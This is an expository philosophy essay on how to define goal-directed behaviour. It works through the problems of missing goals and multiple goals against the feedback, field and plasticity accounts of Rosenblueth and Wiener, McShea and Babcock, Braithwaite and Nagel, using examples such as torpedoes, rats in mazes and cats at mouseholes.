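# Missing goals and multiple goals in the analysis of purposive behaviour

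## Acting for a goal, and two problems in defining it

Purposive behaviour is behaviour that a person or an animal produces for the sake of some outcome, and people commonly explain it by naming the outcome. McDonough (2020), in the *Introduction* to a history of the subject, gives the examples of children who go to zoos to see animals and hippos that lie in mud to cool themselves. Philosophers call such explanations teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. People use these explanations easily, but it is much harder to say what makes one true. Much of the difficulty arises because people and animals often act for goals they never reach, and because one act can suit several goals, though the agent (whoever or whatever acts) may have acted for only one of them.

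The goal of an act is the outcome the agent acts to bring about, whether or not it occurs. The goal-object is the thing the goal concerns. For example, a hunting cat has the goal of catching a mouse, and the mouse is the goal-object. The distinction matters because a hunt can fail when the mouse is out of reach and also when there is no mouse.

### How a later outcome can explain an earlier act

Zerella, in *Teleological Explanations*, gives the example of a trip to the refrigerator. A psychological explanation of the trip would be inadequate if it left out the goal of getting food. But the person gets the food only after walking across the kitchen. If the goal explains the walk, and explaining an event means giving its cause, then something later seems to have caused something earlier. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, calls this the problem of backwards causation. Rosenblueth, Wiener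 and Bigelow, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), thought it was the main reason teleology had become discredited.

Ducasse, in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926), traced the puzzle to a confusion between two kinds of law. To explain a fact, on his view, is to suppose something that would have been enough to produce it under a known law of the form "if X, then Y". For example, the apple fell because somebody shook the tree. Other laws have the form "Y only if X", such as "a plant will live only if moisture is present". The plant's later survival cannot explain the moisture under that law, because the survival has not happened yet. But the moisture could be there because a gardener wants the plant to live, believes that it needs water and therefore waters it. The plant's survival then enters the explanation "not as something true, but only as something believed".

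Ducasse defined an act as purposive if the agent believes that doing X will bring about Y, the agent desires Y, and that belief and desire jointly cause the agent to do X. A prospector who digs for gold meets all three conditions. Ducasse thought that a squirrel storing nuts does not, since nobody would credit it with believing that the nuts will keep it from starving next winter.

There is also a shorter reply to the worry about backwards causation. Tugby, in *Teleology*, points out that a teleological explanation does not entail that the later event ever happens. A knife can have the function of cutting and never cut anything, in which case there is no later event to influence the earlier one. This seems right, but it makes "for the sake of" harder to define. If the outcome may never occur, the phrase cannot relate the act to an actual later event, so a definition has to relate the act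 to something else.

### Why the search began with behaviour

Many philosophers and scientists wanted a reductive analysis of goal-directedness, one that uses no words such as purpose, goal or intention, even though Ducasse's definition may seem sufficient for adult human beings. One reason was to avoid circularity. A desire for gold already has a goal, so a definition that starts from desires seems to assume what it is meant to define. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) raises a similar objection to tracing a machine's goal to its designer's intentions, which explains one teleological notion by means of another. Ducasse saw no conflict between purpose and mechanism, and he accepted that belief and desire might turn out to be patterns of nerve current, but his definition does not specify which patterns.

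Another concern was which things a definition should cover. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts that the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel rejected definitions in terms of intention because they make no sense of goals in organisms without beliefs, in the parts of organisms or in machines. One of Nagel's examples was a tadpole's development into a frog. Ducasse had instead concluded that whatever cannot believe and desire cannot have purposes. There was also a more general wish to keep a useful vocabulary without its old associations. Biologists in every branch of their subject speak of what things are for, but, as Garson notes, modern science has no place for final causes or a divine maker. If each statement about a goal had an equivalent in terms of ordinary mechanism, biologists could go on talking as they do.

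Behaviour was the natural place to look for such an equivalent, since it is public. As early as 1917, Perry set out in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* to study purpose "as an objective phenomenon". Rosenblueth and colleagues described a method that considers an object's output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that modify it), but not its inner workings. This let them treat animals and machines alike, and they defined teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by feedback from a goal. Nagel also argued for starting from behaviour, on the grounds that observers judge an organism's goals reliably without seeing the inner program that controls it, so their judgement must rest on what the organism does. Okasha objects that this confuses how we can tell that something has a goal with what its having a goal consists in. This is a good objection,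 because behaviour might be excellent evidence of a goal without being what makes it the goal.

Tugby defines two technical terms from this tradition, plasticity and persistence, without mentioning purposes. Plasticity is the capacity to reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes. Persistence is the capacity to compensate for disturbances, within some range, and so stay on course for the same outcome. A falcon shows plasticity when it reaches a vole from wherever in the field it starts, and persistence when it alters its flight as the vole runs.

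### The missing-goal problem

Suppose that Ducasse's prospector digs all summer in a hill that contains no gold. He was still digging for gold, and "he wanted gold" is still a good explanation of the hole. Such cases raise the missing-goal problem for a definition of acting for a goal. An actual causal relation requires two events that both occur, so a goal that never occurs cannot be one of its terms. The prospector's digging did not cause a discovery of gold, because there was no discovery.

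A goal can be missing in more than one way, and a definition that handles one may fail on another. In the mildest case, the goal-object exists but the agent fails to reach it. For example, a prospector sinks his shaft ten metres to the left of the gold in a hill. Tugby's *Teleology* gives the example of a homing missile that misses because its target sends out decoys. In these cases, the goal-object may well have had some effect on the agent. Other prospectors and missiles have also succeeded, so anyone trying to identify the goal of a failed attempt can compare it with successes of the same kind.

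In the second form the goal-object is absent, or does not exist at all. The hill without gold is a case of absence, because gold exists elsewhere and the prospector may have handled some. Tugby also describes scientists who search for a chemical element that does not exist. Nobody has ever found it, and nothing fits the description that guides the search, so the element cannot have sent the searchers any signal. In the philosophy of mind, Chisholm's *Intentional Inexistence* takes up Franz Brentano's thesis that mental phenomena have a "direction upon an object" that need not be real. Diogenes, for example, could look for an honest man whether or not there was one in Athens.

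Last, the goal may be impossible. For centuries geometers tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that pi is transcendental, which implies that no such construction exists. The geometers were still trying to do something definite, which was different from trying to trisect an angle, though that is also impossible. But they could not have succeeded with any amount of luck or skill, so a definition of acting for a goal cannot appeal even to a possible success in this case.

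### The multiple-goals problem

The multiple-goals problem is that one act can fit several goals, and an analysis has to identify which of them the agent did it for. For example, a woman who leaves home and walks down a street that passes first the baker and then the post office could have set out for either.

A woman walking to the baker for bread may have no business at the post office further along the street, but every step brings her nearer to it and to everything else in that direction. Her behaviour fits several goals although she has only one. The philosopher Israel Scheffler wrote of a "difficulty of multiple goals", using the example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole but, judging by its posture alone, might be waiting for a bird. Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries in the night while his parents sleep through it. He may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, but because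 nobody came, nothing that happened afterwards shows which.

Alternatively she needs both bread and stamps, and today she has gone out for the bread and means to leave the stamps until tomorrow. Now the agent has several goals and acts for one. This is harder, because a list of everything she wants no longer answers the question. She desires the stamps, and she believes, correctly, that this street leads to them. The first two conditions in Ducasse's definition hold for both errands, so only the third, about which desire did the causing, could tell them apart. (She might also have gone out for both, in which case a correct analysis ought to return both. The problem is to get the right answer, which need not be a single goal.)

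A means is an act or an intermediate outcome that an agent brings about for the sake of something further. For example, someone crosses the road to reach the shop, and goes to the shop to buy bread. Means can raise the multiple-goals problem again. Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, imagines someone who sees the last bus about to leave, runs for it and misses it by a wide margin. The runner may have been trying to get there before it left, or hoping that the driver would notice and wait. Either would have been a way of catching the bus. The runner may not be able to say which it was, having felt only dismay, but there could still be a particular reason why the runner ran.

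A side effect is an outcome that an act produces but for which the agent did not act. The woman's walk to the baker wears down her shoes. This happens every time, and she knows it, but she does not walk in order to wear them down. Getting bread and wearing down her shoes are both effects of the walk, so causation alone does not distinguish the goal from the side effect. Zerella lists telling functions from mere side effects among the main challenges for any account of goal-directedness.

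### Three tests and a dilemma

These cases provide three tests for any definition. First, it must allow for goals that agents do not reach, including goals whose objects do not exist and goals that nobody could reach. Second, it must pick out the right goal, and not a side effect or an errand the agent intended for another day. Third, it must exclude things that have no goals. Critics have long argued that behavioural definitions fail the first and third tests. Garson calls these difficulties the problem of goal-failure and the problem of vacuousness, respectively.

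The third test needs care because people disagree about which things have goals. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl comes to rest at the same place from many starting points, and Nagel wanted a definition that excluded it. Tugby wonders whether we might instead grant it a very low degree of goal-directedness. Ducasse took a stricter view of a water tank with a ball float, which refills itself whenever the level drops. He argued that we read our own interest into the tank when we call the restored level an "end" and not just an "effect". The test is therefore most useful on cases that hardly anybody disputes, such as a river flowing to the sea.

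A circular definition could easily pass all three tests. For example, "An agent does X for the sake of Y when the agent does X in order to bring Y about" is true of every case above but doesn't explain any of them. An analysis must therefore be reductive as well as pass the tests.

This demand leads to a dilemma. If the definition uses a strict relation between act and goal, such as that the act causes the outcome, it implies that the prospector in the barren hill had no goal, which is false. The definition could instead use a looser causal relation, such as that the act tends to produce the outcome, makes it more likely, or is one of the conditions without which it would not occur. That may allow the prospector a goal, but a relation loose enough to connect his digging to gold he never found may also connect it to many other things he never found. Tugby argues that once behavioural theorists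 accept goals that never come about, they face the question of what makes one thing the goal and not another. This problem goes beyond how an onlooker could identify the goal. If a goal consists only in behaviour, and the behaviour fits five goals equally well, it is hard to see what could make one of them the right answer.

The difficulty remains when the action succeeds. A prospector who digs and finds gold has also caused a hole, a heap of spoil and a sore back, so even the strict relation, which requires the action to cause the outcome, admits outcomes that were not his goal. Loosening the relation to include whatever the action tends to produce makes the problem worse, because digging tends to produce blisters far more reliably than gold.

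## Defining purpose by signals from a target

One way to avoid the dilemma is to look for a causal relation that runs from the goal-object to the agent. A cat chasing a mouse receives light from it throughout the chase, and the mouse is there before the cat moves. Rosenblueth and colleagues based their 1943 definition on such relations.

They reached the definition by dividing behaviour into narrower and narrower classes. They defined behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that can be detected from outside. They called it active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone or a bird soaring on the wind. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a "final condition" in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in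 space" with another object or event. For a torpedo, the final condition would be contact with a ship.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague. They defended the idea of purpose by arguing that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to the mouth, not which muscles to contract or in what order. They also denied that all machines are purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition, and a gun works just as well when somebody fires it at random. They thought a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism was different, because its purpose is intrinsic to how it performs.

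### One cycle of a torpedo's steering

Feedback occurs when some of a machine's output returns to it as input. Positive feedback adds to the original signal, as in some electrical amplifiers. In negative feedback, the machine responds to how far it is off target, and its response reduces that error. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

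Suppose a torpedo has an underwater microphone on each side of its nose and steers by the noise of a ship's propellers. The ship is ahead and to the left, so the left microphone picks up the louder sound. The steering gear turns the rudder to the left, by an amount that depends on the difference between the two sounds. As the torpedo turns, the difference shrinks and the rudder straightens. If the ship changes course, the sounds differ again and the cycle repeats, until the torpedo hits the ship or runs out of fuel.

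Every cause in this cycle comes before its effect. The sound that turns the rudder left the ship a moment earlier. It is therefore odd that Rosenblueth and colleagues called purposefulness "quite independent of causality". Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, thinks they most likely meant that causes belong to the study of a thing's inner workings, and purposes to the study of its behaviour. Even so, their definition relies on an ordinary causal relation between the ship and the torpedo.

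The definition also uses the word "goal" in two ways. The goal is supposed to be a final condition, contact with the ship, but contact that has not happened cannot produce sound. By "signals from the goal", Rosenblueth and colleagues must have meant signals from the ship, which is the goal-object. The definition therefore allows for contact that never happens, but it requires the ship to exist. Without the ship, there would be no sound and no error to correct, because an error such as being ten degrees off course is measured relative to the ship.

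Rosenblueth and colleagues described a snake that strikes at a frog too quickly for nerve impulses from its eyes to correct the strike. They classed this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas suggests that they were using "feedback" in two senses, so that a signal from the frog starts the strike but does not correct it once it is under way. This explanation fits the snake, which has already seen the frog, but not another of their examples, a machine that somebody has set to hit a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. This machine receives no signal from the object. The person who set it had presumably seen the object, but then the machine's aim comes from that person's purpose, and the definition was not supposed to rely on people's purposes.

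A cat chasing a mouse raises a different difficulty, because it runs towards where the mouse is going to be. That may be an empty patch of floor, which sends the cat no signals. Something in the cat has to work out the position from the mouse's earlier movements, so a real mouse still has to provide the information. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this predictive behaviour and contrasted it with that of an amoeba, which merely follows the source it reacts to. They accepted that an animal's internal organisation limits how well it can predict.

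### Failing to reach a target that exists

Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that follows a moving light and turns too far. The light is then on the machine's other side and stimulates it more strongly, so the machine turns back harder and overshoots again. The swings grow until the machine misses the light altogether.

Correcting an error can make it worse if the correction is too large. Suppose the machine measures its error, *e*, and corrects by *k* times that amount, which leaves an error of (1 − *k*)*e*. If *k* is 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. If *k* is 1.5, the machine overshoots to −5 degrees, then to 2.5, and eventually settles. If *k* is 2.5, the errors run 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 and keep growing.

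Nahas recounts that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshot when they tried to pick up a pencil and then swung out of control. Rosenblueth at once recognised purpose tremor, a condition that often follows injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Rosenblueth and colleagues described such a patient in 1943. He shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when someone asks him to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

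These failures are a problem for the definition if we read it strictly. Rosenblueth and colleagues explained that the feedback in such cases becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. Since teleological behaviour requires negative feedback, the machine would seem to stop behaving teleologically just as it begins to miss. But only something with a goal can fail to reach it. A small repair can save the definition. In the arithmetic above, every correction is towards the light, and only its size is wrong. An observer could therefore identify the target from the corrections and also measure how far off the machine was at each moment.

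A target that was never there can't send signals to guide behaviour. Suppose someone wakes in the dark and reaches toward the bedside table for a glass, having forgotten that it is in the kitchen. The hand touches a book and then a lamp, and each touch changes its path. These touches are signals, but none of them comes from the glass. The glass is a definite distance away, but that distance has no effect on the hand. A chemical element that does not exist isn't at any distance from the scientists who search for it.

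A defender might reply that Rosenblueth and colleagues required signals from the goal only "at some time". The person in bed saw the glass earlier, and a prospector digging in a barren hill may have handled gold before. But that gold is not the gold he hopes to find. He has also handled bread and tobacco, so past contact with gold does not show that he is digging for it.

### The exchange of 1950

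The philosopher Taylor (1950) criticised the terms of the definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He observed that a static object would count as behaving if the things around it moved. He also noted that Rosenblueth and colleagues had not defined "correlation", and took them to mean only that two things are related in some way. On that reading, final conditions are very common. A car that runs out of petrol beside a church has supplied its own energy and ended up in a definite spatial relation to the church, but nobody would infer that the church was its goal.

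Negative feedback was meant to exclude cases like the car. But Taylor restated negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as the effects of a thing's behaviour acting back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. The torpedo's steering, for example, reduces the difference between two sounds. We could describe these corrections as equalising the sounds, approaching the propellers or attacking the ship, and the feedback is the same under each description. Taylor thought it would be difficult to identify the goal of any inanimate thing without tacitly introducing human purposes. We call the ship the target partly because we know that navies use torpedoes to attack ships.

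Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied by imagining a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver, and implied that it would make none. *The Engineering of Purpose* uses the passage as an epigraph.

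This is persuasive as long as the man is on the road. But suppose he has already left town by train. A human driver who does not know this may keep circling the streets to find him. The mechanical car receives no signals from him, so by the 1943 definition he cannot be its target. Its controls might also make it circle the streets, but then whatever makes the circling a search for this man must be in the controls.

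Identifying the goal-object by its signals also counts some mistakes as successes. Suppose the torpedo hits a noisy decoy instead of the ship that dropped it. If the goal-object is whatever sends the signals, then the decoy was the goal-object and the torpedo succeeded. We may accept this for a torpedo, but it is harder to accept for a cat that hears leaves rustle, pounces and finds no mouse. The cat was hunting a mouse and mistook the leaves for one, but the definition implies that it was hunting leaves and caught them.

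Nahas notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener also revised their classification to allow passive behaviour to be purposeful, as when a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel moves. This makes the third test, excluding things that have no goals, harder to pass. A weighted wheel tends to stop in one place, but so do many things that nobody thinks have goals. Saying that the wheel has only a little purpose does not help much without an account of what purpose is.

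Taylor wrote a rejoinder in the same year. He granted that the reply had removed some difficulties, but he now explicitly raised the missing goal as an objection. People can pursue things that do not exist, and no behaviour can be correlated with such a thing or respond to signals from it. He also pointed out that agents do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are. His own account, modelled on Ducasse's, relied on belief and desire.

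The objection about missing goals seems decisive against the definition as Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote it, but it does not rule out every use of feedback. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps comparing the room's temperature with its setting even if the room never gets that warm, because the setting exists whether or not the outcome occurs. But the setting is inside the thermostat, and Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately excluded the inner workings of things from their 1943 method.

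### Fields instead of targets

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, also hold that guidance comes from outside the thing guided. In their field theory, the guide is a field, a large physical structure that surrounds the smaller thing it guides. The torpedo travels within the field of sound around the ship. If a current pushes it off course, the sound is still there to redirect it, which explains its persistence. It can also start from anywhere within the field, which explains its plasticity.

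A field does not have to come from the goal-object. A dung beetle rolls a ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, which reduces the chance that other beetles will steal it. McShea and Babcock explain that the beetle keeps to its line by using the Milky Way as a reference. The beetle isn't trying to reach the Milky Way, and it gets no signals from the stars about where its journey will end.

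This allows for several kinds of failure. A dung beetle that loses its ball to a thief was guided by the same stars as one that keeps its ball. Babcock and McShea (2023) treat it as a hallmark of teleology that things are not predetermined to reach their ends. A field may also outlast a goal-object. McShea and Babcock describe a bacterium that moves towards higher concentrations of food and recovers from deviations as long as it stays within the gradient. If the richest patch of food disappeared while the bacterium was on its way, but the gradient around it lasted a little longer, the field would still guide the bacterium towards food that was no longer there.

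So a field that is present can sometimes stand in for a missing goal. But if the field need not come from the goal, something else has to connect the two. A moth may fly towards a lamp while a cockroach runs away from it, so the field of light they share cannot alone determine where each is going. McShea and Babcock do give internal mechanisms a role. When a sunflower tracks the sun, mechanisms inside the plant turn the head, while sunlight provides the information about which way to turn. *Field goals*, an abstract about the theory, adds that without the sun's rays the head would stop moving because it would have no direction. This shows that the plant depends on the light for guidance, but not that the light is its goal. A driver may also have to stop if her headlights fail at night, even though they are not her destination.

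*Living systems are targeted* (2025), a critique of field theory, describes the theory as treating all systems as functional by-products of their relations to fields. This may understate the role McShea and Babcock give internal mechanisms. But the moth and the cockroach suggest that these mechanisms must do more than carry out instructions from a field, because the difference between the two animals' goals lies in how each responds to the light.

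The prospector in the barren hill is a harder case, because the hill has no gold to produce a field. McShea and Babcock say that markets and advertising are economic fields that guide people to some extent, so the market for gold may guide his digging, but his neighbours are in the same market and do not dig. People can also profit in that market by selling shovels to prospectors, so even in his case the market does not determine that the goal is finding gold.

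Alternatively, the field could be inside the prospector. McShea and Babcock require a field to be external to the thing it guides, but it can be internal to the organism. In a fruit fly embryo, for example, molecular gradients lie outside the individual cells they guide but inside the embryo. McShea and Babcock suggest that neural fields may be involved in wants and intentions in a similar way. A neural field could exist without any gold in the hill, so the prospector could still have his goal under this theory. But the field's being larger than the things it guides does not explain what makes it a desire for gold. For that, the theory would also need an explanation of how a state of the brain can represent gold.

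Fields also overlap, which brings back the multiple-goals problem. McShea and Babcock point out that a beetle has other control systems besides the one that keeps it aligned with the stars, including some that respond to the odours of dung and mates. They describe human wants as competing similarly. For example, a person who would rather do something else decides to clear the pinecones from the yard, because that intention is the net result of all their wants. This is a reasonable account of what someone does when their wants conflict.

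It is less helpful when they pull in the same direction. If two ships lie one behind the other, the sound of each could keep a torpedo on the same course, and the course would not show which ship was the target. We might say that the target is whichever ship affects the steering, or both if both do. That answer is harder to apply to the woman who walks to the baker today and means to buy stamps tomorrow at a post office on the same street. Her desires for bread and for stamps both favour this street, and the net result is the same walk whether she has gone out for one or for both. Field theory would need some way to show that her desire for stamps, though present, was not guiding her today. The John Templeton Foundation's *purpose agency and field theory*, a page about a grant to develop the theory, lists among the matters that still need work what counts as a directing field and how fields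 direct things.

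## Defining purpose by many routes to one outcome

A definition of purpose can also rest on where an animal's behaviour ends up, regardless of what guides it. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, describes a rat in a maze with food at its centre. The rat reaches the food from any entrance, and if someone blocks a passage, it takes another or climbs over the obstacle. Getting the food looks like its goal because so many routes end there. This definition applies whether the rat finds the food by smell or from memory, so the target need not send signals.

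The philosopher Richard Braithwaite and, a few years later, Nagel each worked this idea into a formal definition.

### Braithwaite's variancy

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), Braithwaite began with a system, such as an animal or a machine, in some initial state. He called the outside circumstances that affect it over a period its field conditions. (These are unrelated to the fields of McShea and Babcock.) He assumed that, for a given initial state, each complete set of field conditions *f* determines a single causal chain, *c*(*f*), which includes everything the system goes on to do.

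Now choose a type of outcome, Γ (gamma). The variancy of Γ is the class of all the sets of field conditions whose chains end in Γ:

φ(Γ) = { *f* : *c*(*f*) ends in Γ }

On the basic definition, behaviour is directed at Γ if it meets two conditions. First, the field conditions that actually hold must belong to the variancy, so the behaviour does end in Γ. Second, the variancy must have other members, so the behaviour would also have ended in Γ under different conditions. This second condition is Braithwaite's version of plasticity.

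Suppose that we put the same hungry rat at the south entrance of a maze under five different sets of conditions.

| Field conditions | What the rat does | Eats the food? | Reaches the centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁: every passage is open | Walks up the middle passage | Yes | Yes |
| *f*₂: a wall closes the middle passage | Goes round by the east passage | Yes | Yes |
| *f*₃: a low hurdle stands in every passage | Climbs the hurdle in the middle passage | Yes | Yes |
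| *f*₄: high walls close every passage | Scratches at a wall | No | No |
| *f*₅: the food is gone but its smell remains | Walks up the middle passage and sniffs around | No | Yes |

The variancy of eating the food is {*f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃}. A rat that eats under *f*₁ therefore meets both conditions, and anyone could establish this by watching rats, without mentioning what the rats want.

However, the variancy of reaching the centre is {*f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃, *f*₅}, which has an extra member. If a larger variancy made an outcome a better candidate for the goal, the rat's goal would be to reach the centre of the maze. The rat probably goes there only as a means to eating, but a reductive definition can use the idea of a means only if that idea is first explained without mentioning purposes.

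Counting the members of a variancy is also harder than it looks from the table. Kodaj discusses the philosopher Andrew Woodfield's objection that we can make any behaviour plastic by describing its starting states finely enough. Suppose a defective rat finds the food from only one starting state. Moving a single molecule gives us a second starting state from which it finds the food, and we can repeat this until the variancy is enormous. Kodaj replies that we should describe the outcome and the events leading up to it at the same level of detail. This answers the molecule example, but it doesn't establish how many differences of a reasonable size the rat has to cope with. Braithwaite and Nagel both accepted that plasticity comes in degrees, which seems sensible.

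### Nagel's compensating changes

A boulder rolling down a hillside through long grass will reach the bottom however the grass lies. Its variancy is large only because the grass makes no difference to it. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel considered only changes that would have made a difference if the system had not responded to them.

*Teleology* sets out his version in detail. A system S is in, or could be in, a state G. S has several parts whose condition affects whether it is in G, and a state variable records the condition of each part. Suppose that S is in G. A primary variation is a change in one variable that would take S out of G if the other variables kept their values. S is "directively organised" towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change so that S stays in G or returns to it. Nagel added a variable for the environment, so that a change outside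 the system can also count as a primary variation.

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes a standard example, the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. Suppose, using simplified figures, that drinking adds 2 units of water an hour, the muscles release 3 and the kidneys remove 5. Equal amounts enter and leave the blood, so the concentration is steady. Then the animal starts to drink 4 units an hour. If the kidneys and muscles carried on as before, the blood would gain 2 units every hour, so the extra drinking is a primary variation. Instead, the kidneys speed up and the muscles slow down until the blood is back at 90 per cent. Rates of 6 for the kidneys and 2 for the muscles would then keep it there, since 4 + 2 = 6.

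The system can compensate only within limits. If the kidneys can remove at most 8 units an hour and the muscles can stop releasing water altogether, the system can cope with an intake of up to 8 units an hour. Nagel held that the wider the range of primary variations a system can compensate for, the more directively organised it is. He did not specify how the system compensates, so the definition covers a thermostat as well as a kidney.

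### Pendulums and balls in bowls

The definition also seems to cover a pendulum. Let G be the state in which the bob hangs still at its lowest point. If a gust of wind moves the bob out of G, gravity pulls it back, and it swings less and less until it comes to rest in G again. The same goes for a ball in a bowl, which returns to the bottom after a push in any direction.

Nagel admitted that plasticity and persistence occur in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". He thought that if all of these were goal-directed, the concept would no longer distinguish anything and we could do without it. Bedau adds that if we accept every such system as goal-directed, a faulty system would have the wrong goal. Suppose a faulty thermostat holds a room at 14 degrees when the dial is at 20. It returns the room to 14 degrees after every disturbance, so 14 degrees would be its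 goal, and we could no longer say that it was failing to reach 20.

Bedau also rejects the suggestion that we call a system goal-directed when we take an interest in where it ends up. There are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

Kodaj denies that the ball is persistent. If we put barriers on the inside of the bowl, so that it resembles the maze, the ball gets stuck behind one of them and does not go round it. But the ball does recover from being pushed, and high walls would stop the rat too. Persistence always has a limited range, so the barriers show only that the ball is persistent over a much narrower range than the rat.

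Nagel himself answered that the variables controlling a goal-directed system must be independent of one another. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The pendulum fails this condition. When a bob of mass *m* hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of *mg* sin θ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. By the laws of nature, then, how far the wind has moved the bob determines the restoring force.

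Nagel contrasted this with the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins a shaft with two weighted arms. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. While the governor is connected, the spread of the arms depends on the engine's speed. But when the governor is disconnected, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, because no known law of nature links the two.

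Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, describes independence as a serious problem that Nagel did not discuss in 1961 but took up in the lectures. Suppes also notes that the condition is relative to the laws we know, and that Nagel was content with this. In 1961 Nagel had remarked that people before Newton thought rising smoke was goal-directed, and he left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. This position is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to define what goals are, because whether a rat is after food presumably does not depend on how much physics anyone knows.

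Bedau asks which variables have to be independent and finds counterexamples to each answer. If any two variables that govern the behaviour will do, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band has a goal, because its motion depends on both gravity and the temperature, which changes the length of the band. If the system needs two independent forces that restore it to G, as the kidneys and muscles restore the blood, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath still has a goal. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated with each other excludes the pendulum with the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, each of which responds only to the water in the blood.

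Alternatively, the forces that disturb a system might have to be independent of those that restore it. This excludes all the pendulums, but it also excludes the blood, because in any properly working system the restoring forces match the disturbances. Nagel therefore revised the condition to disregard any match that the system itself brings about, which is why he imagined disconnecting the governor. Bedau replies that we can do the same with the marble by shattering the bowl. The forces that disturb the marble are then independent of those that used to restore it, so the marble and bowl meet the revised condition.

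Bedau's objection seems to succeed, although a defender of Nagel could reply that shattering the bowl destroys part of the system, whereas disconnecting the governor leaves both parts intact. We could instead lift the marble out and put it on the table next to the bowl. Both would be undamaged, and no law of nature would then link the marble's movements to the slope of the bowl's sides. Requiring negative feedback would exclude pendulums more directly, as Tugby notes. However, if feedback means signals from a target, this requirement would bring back the problem of missing targets.

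Even a condition that excluded every pendulum would only help determine which things have goals, not what goal an animal had when it failed.

### The dog behind the door

Scheffler argued in a 1959 paper, *Thoughts on teleology*, and again in a 1963 book that Braithwaite's definition could not deal with failure. One of his examples, as Tugby reports it, is a dog trapped in a cave. The dog paws at the door, and it seems clear that it is trying to get out, but the door never opens.

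In Braithwaite's terms, the field conditions that actually hold include a door that stays shut, and the chain they determine ends with the dog still in the cave. These conditions therefore do not belong to the variancy of getting out, so the basic definition implies that the dog was not pawing at the door in order to get out, which is false. The mistaken premise is that behaviour directed at an outcome must attain it. The objection does not apply to plasticity, because the dog may have tried its paws, teeth and shoulder, and perhaps it would have left by any gap it found.

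We could try to identify a goal from what has happened on other occasions. Scheffler noted that the theory allows us to ascribe a goal only after observing the conditions under which similar behaviour has occurred in the past, and he went on to consider what an animal has learned. Dogs that paw at doors often do get out, so we have plenty of past cases to draw on, but we have none for a goal that nobody has ever reached, such as discovering an element that does not exist. It is also unclear which past behaviour counts as similar. Pawing at doors has also got dogs fed and scolded, and to choose among these results we would already need to know this dog's goal.

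### The cat and the bowl of cream

Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the chain actually reach the goal. The definition would then keep only its variancy condition, which requires that several sets of field conditions would lead to Γ from the system's present state. The dog meets this condition because it would get out if the door opened, if somebody broke it down, or if part of the cave wall collapsed.

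This still leaves out impossible goals, such as squaring the circle, because their variancy is empty.

For possible goals, though, the revised definition has the opposite fault, which Scheffler showed with the cat at the mousehole. No mouse has appeared, but if one did, the cat would chase it, and this could happen in many ways, so catching a mouse meets the definition. But the cat would also go to a bowl of cream if one were within range. Scheffler pointed out that some hypothetical sets of conditions, together with what the cat is doing now, determine "a cream-attaining causal chain". The bowl could be on the left, on the right or behind a chair, so getting cream also has a variancy with many members. The revised definition therefore implies that the cat is crouching at the mousehole as much for the sake of cream as for the sake of a mouse.

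This attacks the premise, which the dog example left intact, that an outcome counts as the goal whenever the agent would reach it from its present state under a variety of conditions. The premise did less harm in the original definition, which also required actual success and so ruled out most of the alternatives. Under that definition, a cat that catches a mouse and gets no cream was not directed at cream. Without the success requirement, nothing in the definition rules out cream as the cat's goal.

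Choosing the outcome with the largest variancy would not help. Because mice run away, there may well be more conditions under which the cat would get the cream than catch a mouse.

A more promising reply is that crouching helps a cat to catch a mouse but not to get cream. That is surely part of why we think it is waiting for a mouse. But to use this fact, we would have to compare what happens when the cat crouches with what would happen if it did something else. The variancy does not include that comparison, since it takes the cat's present state as given and varies only the conditions around it. Even with the comparison, we could not always identify the cat's goal, because crouching is also a good way to catch a bird.

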